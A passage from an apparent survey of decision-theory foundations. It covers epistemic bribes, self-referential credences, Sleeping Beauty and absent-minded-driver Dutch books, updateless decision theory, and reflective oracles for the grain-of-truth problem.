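If Emily believes her eyes, her credence x that there is a child in front of her is 1, and each of the other ten children has an even chance of coming out. She then minimizes her expected squared error by having a credence of 1/2 that each will come out, which gives a total error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could make herself certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten would come out. She could be certain of that too, so her total error would be 1, all from her false belief about the child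 she can see. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe and argues that an account of rationality based only on accuracy implies that Emily should take it.

In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) reply that the calculation leaves out most of what Emily believes. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the first summerhouse child is out, she must also be certain that the two children aren't both out. This last belief is false, but the eleven-proposition score doesn't count it. They therefore score every proposition in the algebra.

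There are 2,048 combinations of children who might be out. If Emily takes the bribe, she is certain of one combination when another is true. Half of all propositions have the same truth value in both combinations, so she is exactly right about those and completely wrong about the rest. Her average squared error is 0.5, the highest a coherent agent can have. If she refuses the bribe, her average squared error is just under 0.25.

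This removes the reason to take Greaves's bribe, but Joyce and Weatherson say that their theorem covers only bribes that require certainty in a maximally specific falsehood. They suspect that accepting smaller bribes will often lower expected error, and it can do so even in Emily's case. If she lowers her credence in the visible child to 0.4, has a credence of 0.8 in each of the others, and treats the children as independent, her expected average error over the whole algebra is about 0.2485, slightly less than the 0.2498 she would expect if she refused. Scoring the whole algebra doesn't affect Caie's result, because the algebra for S adds only the certain proposition and the impossible one, and an agent can be exactly right about both.

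### Judging a state or the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, instead object to what the bribe argument compares. In an example they take from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man who buys margarine when his shopping list says butter has made a mistake in what he bought, but a detective recording his purchases who writes down butter has made a mistake in her notes. Actions are good when they make the world fit what we want, while beliefs are good when they fit the world as it is. Konek and Levinstein conclude that rationality concerns how well a state of belief fits the world, not how much accuracy an agent would produce by adopting it.

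Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She can tell that all eleven children are out, so she should think that being certain they are all out would be more accurate than her own credences. If she adopted that state, the summerhouse children would become less likely to come out, but that doesn't make it a less accurate description of how things are now. She will find no state better than her own only if she believes what she sees and has a credence of 1/2 that each of the other children will come out. Konek and Levinstein agree that taking the bribe is the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy, but they deny that this makes the resulting beliefs rational.

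Campbell-Moore sides with them and works out what each kind of comparison implies for the probabilistic liar. Suppose the agent starts with credence 1/3 in S and 2/3 in not-S.

| How the agent compares credences | Best credence in S | Best credence in not-S |
|---|---|---|
| By the error each would have if adopted | 1/2 | 1 |
| By expected error, using its current credences | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| By error in the actual world, where its current credences make S true | 1 | 0 |

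The first row is Caie's rule. The second is the comparison used in the usual accuracy argument, which supports coherence because any coherent agent expects its own credences to be the most accurate. Campbell-Moore objects that this comparison doesn't account for the fact that some of the agent's beliefs are about itself. For example, Sophie is certain that a coin landed tails but also certain that her own credence in heads is 1. By this comparison, she has no reason to change either belief.

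Campbell-Moore prefers the third comparison, which uses what the agent knows about itself. But for S, this comparison would make the agent switch between credences of 0 and 1 forever. Moving from 1/3 to 1 makes S false, so the agent should then prefer 0, which would make S true again.

A similar dispute arises over calibration, the match between credences and frequencies. Bas van Fraassen argued that rational credences must at least be able to match the frequency of truths among similar propositions. Suppose Annie has the same credence in each of 100 sentences like S. If that credence is 0.3, all 100 are true, and if it is 0.7, none are. Mahtani, in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, suggests asking only whether somebody could have Annie's credences and be calibrated. An onlooker could, because their credences don't affect sentences about Annie's. In a reply, Caie agrees that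 this is the best way to save van Fraassen's argument, but he doesn't see why calibration should matter unless it is a goal for the agent herself.

Annie's case suggests a test that an observer could use. If an agent's credences in some propositions change while its other circumstances stay the same, and how often those propositions are true changes too, the credences are probably affecting whether the propositions are true.

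### Fixed points

In some cases an agent can find a fixed point, which is a credence that, once held, makes the chance of the proposition equal to that credence. The agent then has no reason to change it. Greaves's version of the promotion case has no cut-off. If Alice's credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x, so 1/2 is a fixed point. If the insomniac's credence that she will sleep is x and her chance of sleeping is 0.2 + 0.6x, her fixed point is also 1/2, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

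A fixed point, where the credence equals the resulting chance, always exists if the chance varies continuously with the credence. At a credence of 0, the chance can't be lower than the credence, and at a credence of 1, it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some credence from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to credences in several propositions. Because fixed-point credences equal the chances, they satisfy the probability laws, and bets priced at those credences have an expected value of zero.

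An agent may not reach a fixed point even if one exists. If Alice starts with a credence of 0.2, her chance is 0.8. If she then moves her credence to 0.8, her chance falls to 0.2, and her next step returns her credence to 0.2. If she instead moved only halfway towards the chance, she would reach the fixed point, 1/2, in one step.

With a threshold there may be no fixed point. For S, the truth value jumps from 1 to 0 as the credence reaches 1/2, so it never equals the credence. Smoothing the jump restores a fixed point but may not help in practice. Suppose Alice's chance of promotion falls steadily from 1 to 0 as her credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The fixed point is still 1/2, but if her credence is off by 0.01, her chance is already 1 or 0.

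There can also be too many fixed points. In another of Greaves's examples, Bob is about to try to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence is a fixed point, so whatever credence Bob has is acceptable by Konek and Levinstein's standard. If he instead evaluates the act of adopting a credence x, his expected squared error is x(1 − x). This is zero when x is 0 or 1, so being certain he will fail is as accurate as being certain he will succeed.

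The most accurate credence can even lead to the worse result. Suppose Bob's chance of getting across equals his credence that he will, up to 0.9, but never goes higher. Certainty that he will fail still has an expected error of zero, while a credence of 0.9 has an expected error of 0.09 and gives him the best chance of getting across. Wanting to survive gives Bob a practical reason to be confident. To use that reason, he has to treat his credence as something to choose, whereas the derivations of expected utility use credences only to evaluate other choices.

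### Repairs for a threshold

When a threshold removes every fixed point, the usual picture of an agent has to change, and the smallest change is to stop using credences as betting prices. Campbell-Moore points out that an agent with a credence of 0.3 in S can work out that S is true, so it should pay up to $1 for a ticket on S. With a credence of 0.7, it should pay nothing. Betting this way avoids the sure loss, but an observer can no longer read the agent's credence in S from its bets, and the Dutch book argument no longer constrains that credence.

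Another option is imprecise credence, in which the agent has a set of credences instead of one. Campbell-Moore counts a set as stable if revising every member gives back the same set. For S, the set containing 0 and 1 is stable, because an agent with credence 0 should move to 1 and an agent with credence 1 should move to 0. But the set doesn't determine the agent's price for a ticket on S. It is also unclear how to measure the accuracy of imprecise credences, since no measure that assigns a single number to each set is strictly proper. Campbell-Moore suggests assigning each set of credences a set of scores, but the details are unfinished.

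In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about the probabilistic liar. If suspending judgment means having no credence in that sentence, Cox's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a number for every proposition.

Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, explores a more radical repair. Some logicians give up part of classical logic to deal with the ordinary liar paradox. Caie argues that they should also accept that statements about what an agent believes can break the laws of classical logic. "Her credence in S is below 1/2" might then be neither true nor false in the ordinary way. This preserves some attractive principles about rational belief, but it gives up part of the classical logic that Cox's derivation and the standard Dutch book theorem both assume.

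The AI researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues kept classical logic and exact probabilities, and weakened self-knowledge instead. In 2013 they proved that a language containing arithmetic and a symbol P for probability has a coherent probability function that describes itself almost exactly. For any sentence A and any rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

If P(S) were 0.3, the function would give probability 1 to "P(S) is between 0.2 and 0.4", and therefore to S, which contradicts 0.3. If P(S) were 0.7, the function would have to give S probability 0, which is also a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every other value except 1/2. An agent with these credences is certain that P(S) is between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer bounds around 1/2, but has a credence of only 1/2 that P(S) is below 1/2. The proof uses a version of the fixed-point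 theorem that allows jumps, as long as every value in between is permitted at the jump.

The drawback is that the agent can never become certain that S is false, even though S is a claim about the agent itself and is false because P(S) is exactly 1/2. The agent's total squared error for S and not-S is 0.50, twice that of Caie's incoherent agent. By the result of Mercier and colleagues, no program can calculate P to arbitrary precision.

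Logical inductors, agents whose prices no efficient trader can exploit without limit, achieve something similar with a program. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a new sentence each day, which says that its own price that day is below 50 cents. They prove that the price of the day's sentence approaches 50 cents.

To see why, suppose a trader buys tickets whenever the price is below 49 cents and gradually stops buying as it rises to 50. Every ticket it buys pays $1, because a price below 50 cents makes the sentence true. If the price fell below 49 cents again and again, the trader's profits would have no limit. Similarly, a trader that sells above 51 cents prevents the price from staying too high. The same argument works for any smaller margin. Logical inductors also learn to predict their own current prices, with an error that shrinks over time.

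On any given day, though, the exact price is either below 50 cents or not. A trader who could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would buy at 49.99 cents and sell at 50, making about 50 cents per ticket every day. The definition of a logical inductor excludes this trader by requiring the amounts traded to change continuously with the prices. An agent whose exact prices are visible to others lacks this protection, so its safest policy is to refuse bets on these sentences.

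## Checking for copies and lapses of memory

An agent that refuses all bets on its own credences can still lose money on an ordinary coin toss if it makes the same bet twice without knowing it. This can happen to a person who forgets the first bet, or to a program run in two places with the same inputs. The derivations leave such agents out because they assume that a single agent makes each choice once. A Dutch book argument counts each ticket once, and each of Savage's acts yields one consequence in each state.

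The theorems also usually treat beliefs as being about what the world is like. This can leave out a self-locating belief that the agent needs, meaning a belief about where, when or which copy it is. In a version of a story by the philosopher John Perry, Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering around a library at Stanford. He finds a biography of Lingens that gives the exact aisle where Lingens is standing, but he can't use it to find his way out until he learns that he is Lingens.

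Conditionalization can fail for these beliefs even when nobody forgets anything. Someone who is certain that it is noon has a credence of 0 in "it is 12:01". When she looks at the clock a minute later and learns that it is 12:01, she cannot conditionalize, because her old credences conditional on that proposition are undefined.

### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga popularized in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

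| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| David Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Elga argues that Beauty can't tell the two tails wakings apart, so she should give them equal credence. If she then learned that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night. He concludes that each of the three possibilities should get 1/3. Lewis replies that she has learned nothing about the coin since Sunday, so her credence in heads should still be 1/2.

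Both rows obey the probability laws, so Cox's theorem can't decide between them. On Lewis's answer, if Beauty learns that it is Monday and conditionalizes, her credence in heads rises to 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that a bookie can then buy a $1 ticket on heads from her for 50 cents on Sunday and sell it back for 67 cents on Monday, so she loses 17 cents however the coin lands. Other halfers (people who answer 1/2) avoid this loss by keeping heads at 1/2 after learning the day, which means giving up conditionalization for self-locating beliefs.

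### A bet that Beauty makes twice

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book that seems to work against all halfers. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on tails at even odds. Each time she wakes, she pays $10 for a ticket that returns $20 if the coin landed heads, a price that looks fair if her credence in heads is 1/2.

| Beauty's gain or loss in dollars | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
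| Monday's ticket | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's ticket | none | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

The bookie has to offer Beauty the ticket at every waking, because if he came only on Monday, she could infer the day from his visit. Hitchcock therefore has him sleep and wake on her schedule. Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders, who answer 1/3, but it fails because Beauty ends up $5 ahead when the coin lands tails if the bookie makes the book's second offer at every waking.

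Briggs found that whether Hitchcock's book works depends on how Beauty makes decisions. Beauty can be sure that if she wakes twice, she will choose the same way both times, since her beliefs and desires will be the same. A causal reasoner ignores this, because buying a ticket now has no effect on what she does on the other day. For a causal halfer, the ticket is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $10 = $0, so she is willing to buy it. An evidential halfer reasons that if she buys now and the coin landed tails, she buys on both days and loses $20. For her, the ticket is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5, so she refuses.

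The same reasoning gives each kind of agent's fair price for a $1 ticket on heads, offered at every waking:

| Credence in heads | Causal: counts only the present bet | Evidential: counts the other waking's bet too |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| 1/3 | 33 cents | 20 cents |

An agent who values a $1 ticket on heads at 20 cents is open to a different Dutch book. On Sunday, she bets $15 on heads at even odds. Each time she wakes, she sells for $5 a ticket that pays $25 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she wins $15 on the Sunday bet and loses $20 on the one ticket she sold. If it lands tails, she loses the $15 but makes $10 from selling two tickets. She loses $5 either way. Briggs proved that agents with a price of 33 cents are safe from Dutch books, provided that their bets give them no evidence about the coin.

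These Dutch books therefore test a credence and a decision rule together. An observer who sees Beauty pay 33 cents can't tell whether she is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. *Bayesian Beauty* notes that this fits poorly with the usual view, on which credences are betting odds and only agents who plan to conditionalize escape Dutch books over time. Thirders escape even though they seem to violate conditionalization, and halfers escape only by not betting at their credences. But *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) argues that, in a modified version of the problem, evidential reasoners face a sure loss whether they are halfers or thirders.

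Measuring accuracy instead of money raises the same question of what to count. Suppose Beauty has credence x in heads each time she wakes. If we add up her squared errors across wakings, her expected error is 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5 × 2x², which is smallest when x = 1/3. If we average them instead, it is 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5x², which is smallest when x = 1/2. Joyce assumes that the agent has each credence once, so his argument gives no basis for choosing between the two.

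### The absent-minded driver

How often an agent chooses can depend on a coin flip, as in Sleeping Beauty, or on the agent's own choice. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who sits in a bar planning his way home along a highway. Exiting at the first junction takes him to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and exiting at the second takes him home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The junctions look the same to him, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

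A plan to exit would take him off the highway at the first junction, so if he can't randomize, his best plan is to keep going. He can do better by randomizing independently at each junction. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². This is largest when p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

When he comes to a junction, he might recalculate. Over many trips with this plan, he would reach the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so his credence that he is at the first should be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he assumes that he will use the same new p at any later junction, his expected payoff is

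0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is largest when p = 1/3. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every junction would earn only 1 on average. He would also have to recalculate again, because he would now reach the second junction less often. The only probability that survives its own recalculation is 4/9, which is worth about 1.19, still less than the original plan.

Nothing has happened since the driver left the bar except that he has reached a junction, as he knew he would. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between the principle of keeping to the best plan unless your information or tastes change and the principle of maximizing expected payoff given what you now believe. They suggest that one way to resolve this conflict is to reject the second principle in cases like this. Savage's states have to be independent of the agent's acts, but whether the driver is at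 the second junction depends on what he did at the first.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that the driver controls only what he does at the junction where he is, so he should treat his choice at the other one as fixed. If he continues there with probability q, Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* shows that raising his probability of continuing now changes his expected payoff at a rate of (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), which is zero when q = 2/3. With that q, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry write in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, that the best plan is always stable in this way.

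The reply removes the contradiction, but it is a weak guide to action, because a driver who is indifferent between exiting and continuing has no reason to continue with probability 2/3. In the post *The absent minded driver*, the computer engineer Wei Dai adds that some problems have several stable choices, only one of which is the best plan, and that this problem has no stable choice if the driver can't randomize. If he would continue at the other junction, exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he would exit at the other junction, he must be at the first one, and continuing will get him home.

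*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) questions the assumption that a driver who changes his action at one junction gets no evidence about what he will do at the next, where his circumstances will be identical. Causal and evidential reasoners disagree about the same assumption in Beauty's case, and the credences that suit each of them follow the same pattern in both cases. An evidential driver can reach the best plan by splitting each route's probability equally among its junctions, as halfers do. Adam Grove and Halpern showed that his expected payoff at a junction then equals the value he gave the plan in the bar.

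### Counterfactual mugging

An agent with a perfect memory can face a similar conflict between planning and acting. In counterfactual mugging, a problem posed by Vladimir Nesov, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, you receive $10,000 only if the predictor foresaw that you would have paid on tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that conditionalizes has a credence of 0 in heads, so its expected value for paying is −$100.

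The two demands that conflict here are what economists call dynamic consistency and consequentialism. As Galanis explains, dynamic consistency requires that the best plan at the start remain best whatever the agent learns. Consequentialism requires that preferences after learning something not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that didn't happen. An expected utility maximizer that conditionalizes normally satisfies both, because what it does after tails doesn't affect what it gets after heads, so the best plan is made up of the best choice in each case. Here, the predictor makes what the agent gets after heads depend on what it does after tails.

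In the discussion of Wei Dai's *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), one commenter says you should keep the $100 because the game is over. Another compares the problem to writing a program that prints 0 or 1. Printing 1 gives you an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100 if you write the program before the toss, but it loses you $100 if you write it after tails. These are different problems, so it isn't obvious why the same program should be best for both. Nesov answers that any program you could write after the toss could have been part of an earlier one, as the instruction for what to do on tails. Refusing to pay is then part of a plan that was worth less from the start.

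Nesov's answer shows why you would want to be committed to paying, but not that refusing is a mistake for someone who never made that commitment and cares only about the money they will actually have. An observer also shouldn't conclude that someone who pays has unusual credences about the coin, since they may have ordinary credences and be choosing by the value of the whole plan.

### Copies and the independence axiom

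Dai argues that uncertainty about one's location also gives reason to doubt the independence axiom. Under that axiom, an agent that prefers A to B should still do so when the same chance of C is mixed into both. This is plausible when the chance concerns which world is actual, since what would have happened in another world needn't matter in this one. But two copies of an agent can exist in the same world, and what happens to one may matter to the other.

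In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press C. You therefore prefer that the original get A if the clone gets B, and B if the clone gets A. If we treat "I am the original" as an ordinary chance event, these preferences violate independence.

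One objection in the discussion is that the axiom doesn't apply because it starts from a preference for A over B, and you have none. But if you are indifferent between the vaccines, the axiom implies that you are also indifferent between A and any mixture of the two, so strictly preferring C violates the axiom. If you can't compare the vaccines at all, you violate completeness instead.

Another commenter says that being in a different location is a different state, so we can work out the utility of each state separately. Dai replies that the same world contains both copies, so neither copy's result has a utility of its own. A third commenter recasts the example as a game in which two players in separate rooms win $100 each if they press buttons for different numbers. Each has a button marked "my room number", so both win by pressing it. Dai agrees but notes that this solution never uses the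 probability of being in either room.

Independence can appear to fail when we describe the gambles wrongly, as another example from the discussion shows. You enter a room twice, forgetting the first visit, and press one of two buttons each time. Button X pays $100 with probability p on each press. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but can pay only once. If p is 0.5, pressing Y on both visits is worth $112.50 on average and pressing X is worth $100. If p is 0.9, Y is worth $148.50 and X is worth $180. Independence seems to require the same choice for every p, because $150 is better than $100. But when you press Y, your chance of getting $150 is less than p, because you may already have won it on a visit you forgot.

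The vaccine example has a similar solution. Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and you think each is equally likely to be the one. If we describe what happens to both copies, pressing A on both sides gives a 50% chance that somebody is immune, and pressing C makes it certain. The preference for C then satisfies independence. So Dai's example seems to show that the prizes in gambles should be whole worlds, and that we may not need a probability of being the original.

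### Ranking policies instead of acts

Nesov's remedy for all these cases is to rank policies. A policy assigns an act to each observation the agent might make, so the agent acts the same way in situations it can't tell apart. The agent evaluates each policy using the credences it had before observing anything, then performs the act that the best policy assigns to what it observes. Under Dai's version, updateless decision theory, the driver continues with probability 2/3 without calculating where he is. Armstrong (2011) extends linked decisions to agents that aren't identical, and claims that this brings certain gains but not that it is the ideal theory.

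Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still holds after this change, because every policy produces a gamble over final outcomes. The driver's plan, for example, gives a 1/3 chance of disaster, a 2/9 chance of home and a 4/9 chance of the motel.

Savage's theorem also applies if each state describes a whole world. "Buy Hitchcock's ticket at every waking" yields +$10 if the coin lands heads and −$20 if it lands tails, so it is an act in Savage's sense. His theorem would then give Beauty a credence in heads but none in "today is Monday", which isn't a set of such states. The states must still be independent of the policy, which is true of a coin toss but not of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. The agent must also still rank acts that no policy produces. In counterfactual mugging, one such act yields $10,000 on heads and costs nothing on tails.

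Jeffrey and Bolker's framework can include propositions such as "I follow this policy". The agent then needs a credence above zero in every policy it considers, which brings back the five-and-ten problem.

The Dutch book argument for the probability laws still applies to the credences the agent starts with, provided we count each ticket once for every time the agent will buy it. The argument for conditionalization is much weaker, because an agent that foresees the bookie's offers and ranks complete responses to them can avoid a sure loss whatever credences it reports on waking. Conditionalizing remains a good shortcut when what the agent does after one observation doesn't affect its payoff after another. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato 2002) gives axioms that yield expected utility and Bayesian updating together, and proves how the two relate to dynamic consistency.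 An agent that pays the predictor after tails can't satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, so an observer can't assume that its later choices reveal updated credences.

Cox's and Joyce's arguments still support the probability laws for beliefs about the world. But an agent that ranks policies doesn't need self-locating credences, though Dai concedes that a method that never uses the probability of being at a particular junction is an unsatisfying account of what the driver should believe.

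Ranking policies also takes more calculation, since two options after each of 20 possible observations make over a million policies. The agent also needs credences from before its first observation, and a program that starts running today may never have had any. Whoever supplies them has to decide which facts to treat as uncertain, and in counterfactual mugging, that decision determines whether the program pays.

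## Checking whether the agent's model can contain the world

An agent that ranks policies has to foresee every observation it might make, and Savage's agent has to foresee just as much, since each of its acts assigns a consequence to every possible state. Savage thought people could do this only in a small world, meaning a situation simple enough to think through completely before choosing. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world.

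### Small worlds and surprises

Binmore thinks this restriction explains where Savage's agent gets her credences. She imagines each thing she might learn, judges intuitively how likely various events would then be, and adjusts these judgments until they are consistent, rather than starting with a prior. Suppose the walker initially gives rain a probability of 0.6 if noon is cloudy, 0.1 if it is clear, and 0.5 overall, and thinks the two kinds of noon equally likely. The first two probabilities imply 0.35 overall, so she has to change at least one of these judgments. Once all her judgments are consistent, a single prior summarizes them, and she can recover them by conditionalizing instead of having to remember them.

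This works only if she has considered everything she might learn. Logical omniscience wouldn't help, because it covers only the propositions she already has. If something happens that she never considered, she has no prior credence in it and so can't condition on it. The credit crunch of 2007–2008 was such an event for many economists. Binmore adds that thinking about the surprise may also reasonably lead her to reverse an earlier judgment about which of two events is more likely.

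*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) extends Savage's theorem to agents whose conception of the possible states and outcomes changes. For example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant may not have thought of tsunamis, or may not have distinguished the directions they could come from. Dietrich gives six axioms under which the planner maximizes expected utility before and after each discovery. Credences in unaffected events keep their ratios, and utilities of unaffected outcomes change only by a positive linear transformation. Some credences never change, much like credences about a fair coin. Savage's theorem is the special case in which awareness stays fixed.

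Suppose the planner's credences are 0.9 in a calm year and 0.1 in a stormy one. If he then thinks of tsunamis and gives them 0.05, the ratio rule requires the other two to become 0.855 and 0.095. The rule doesn't determine the 0.05 itself. It also conflicts with Binmore's view that a surprise can change old comparisons. The rule seems reasonable if the planner has only added a possibility, but less so if the discovery also shows that he misunderstood the sea.

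### When every hypothesis is false

An embedded agent can't prevent surprises by storing a complete model of its world. Its memory is part of that world, so the memory would have to hold a full description of itself and everything else. Compression might solve this storage problem, since a short program can sometimes generate a long history, but the agent must also run the model in time to use it. And if the agent could calculate its next choice before choosing, it could do the opposite and make the prediction wrong.

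A Bayesian can manage without a complete model if one of her hypotheses is true. Suppose she gives the true one a prior weight of 1/1,000. The probability she gives her whole sequence of observations is then always at least 1/1,000 of the probability the true hypothesis gives it. She could give each of the first nine observations half the probability that the true hypothesis does, but not each of the first ten, since 2¹⁰ is more than 1,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that her predictions will almost surely converge on those of the true hypothesis, even if the world keeps changing.

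She loses this guarantee if all her hypotheses are false. Suppose she considers only two, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After three more heads than tails, the odds are 729 to 1, and she will pay almost 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss is heads, though it is worth only 50 cents. At some later point tails will be three ahead and she will be just as sure of the other hypothesis, and she will keep swinging between the two forever.

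Her credences obey the probability laws throughout, so they meet the standard that Cox, de Finetti and Joyce argue for. Her choices can satisfy Savage's postulates too. An observer can detect the problem only by comparing her predictions with what happens, for example by noticing that events she considers 90% likely occur half the time.

### Two agents that model each other

Another agent of the same kind is especially hard to include among the hypotheses. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with each other's source code. If each could predict the other, the first would choose the same as the second while the second chose differently from the first, which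 is impossible. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither program finishes.

The players could instead start uncertain and learn. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that if players in a repeated game maximize expected utility, and each gives the other's actual strategy some positive probability, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategies for agents uncertain about which one in the set their opponent is using.

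A small set of strategies can contain its own best responses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any round by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Consider the strategies "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", for every t. Whatever credences a player has over these, one of them is a best response. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, puts the best response outside the set. Meulemans and colleagues explain that we can't just add the missing strategy, because the other player would then have to consider it, and that player's best response could become another strategy outside the set.

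The set of all computable strategies has a similar gap, because an agent that weighs every one of them can't be computable. This is why AIXI is outside its own set of hypotheses. Giving the agent and its hypotheses an ordinary oracle, a device that answers some questions no program can, doesn't close the gap. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that an optimal predictor for hypotheses that use such an oracle needs a stronger one. The set of all strategies, computable or not, is too large for a prior to give each one a positive weight.

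### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle avoids this regress by sometimes answering at random. We give it a program and a number p. It answers "yes" if the program's chance of outputting 1 is above p and "no" if the chance is below p, but it may randomize if the two are equal. The program can consult the same oracle, even about itself.

Consider a contrary program that asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite:

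1. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been "no".
2. If it always answers "no", the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been "yes".
3. The oracle must therefore randomize, which it may do only if the program's chance of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2. It has to answer "yes" half the time.

Here the random answers make the chance equal 1/2, so the prediction is correct. The probabilistic liar also led an agent towards a credence of 1/2, but the sentence was then false.

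Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist and used them to build agents that treat other agents as an ordinary part of the world. In matching pennies, each player asks the oracle which choice has the higher expected utility. If the second player is more likely to choose heads, the oracle's answer is heads for the first player, but then it is tails for the second. The answers are consistent only if both players choose each side half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, different oracles produce different ones.

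Leike and colleagues applied this to the grain of truth problem, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed and extended the proofs. Their set of strategies contains every strategy that a program can follow using one fixed reflective oracle, including all computable strategies and the best strategies for agents uncertain about which member of the set they face. In a known repeated game with computable payoffs, such agents eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium.

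Agents that don't know the game may never learn it, because they can avoid an option forever if they think it might do permanent damage. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current credences, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. The probability that each agent's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1. However, an agent that uses Thompson sampling doesn't always maximize expected utility by its own credences.

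Earlier impossibility results had suggested that no large set could work. In one, Dean Foster and Peyton Young change the payoffs by small random amounts. The players are then almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so they stop randomizing and can't both predict correctly and choose well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable, so it can't cover arbitrary real-valued changes in the payoffs. The oracle also has enough influence on the players' beliefs to make the two options exactly equal in value.

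No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, the contrary program could calculate, to within 1/3, the oracle's chance of answering "yes" when asked whether the contrary program will output 1. It could then output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Because this output would be certain, the oracle would have to give the correct answer every time, but the program would do the opposite of that answer. Leike and colleagues proved, however, that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit. A program can produce a series of estimates that converge to such an oracle's answers, but nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are at any point.

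The players must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for agents in general, though they think it makes sense for an agent predicting itself and perhaps for members of a common culture. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still consider the grain of truth problem open because they want a set that is natural as well as general. The mathematical problem that Kalai and Lehrer posed has a solution, but no ordinary computer can carry it out exactly.

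### Predicting universes that include the agent

In the work on games, each agent has hypotheses about the other players and the environment. Meulemans and colleagues instead study an agent for which each hypothesis describes a whole universe that generates both its actions and its observations. The agent treats its choice as evidence about which universe it is in.

Suppose two copies of a program play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. One copy gives equal weight to a universe where both cooperate and one where both defect. It expects 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. If it instead kept its credence that the other copy cooperates fixed at 1/2, regardless of its own choice, it would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

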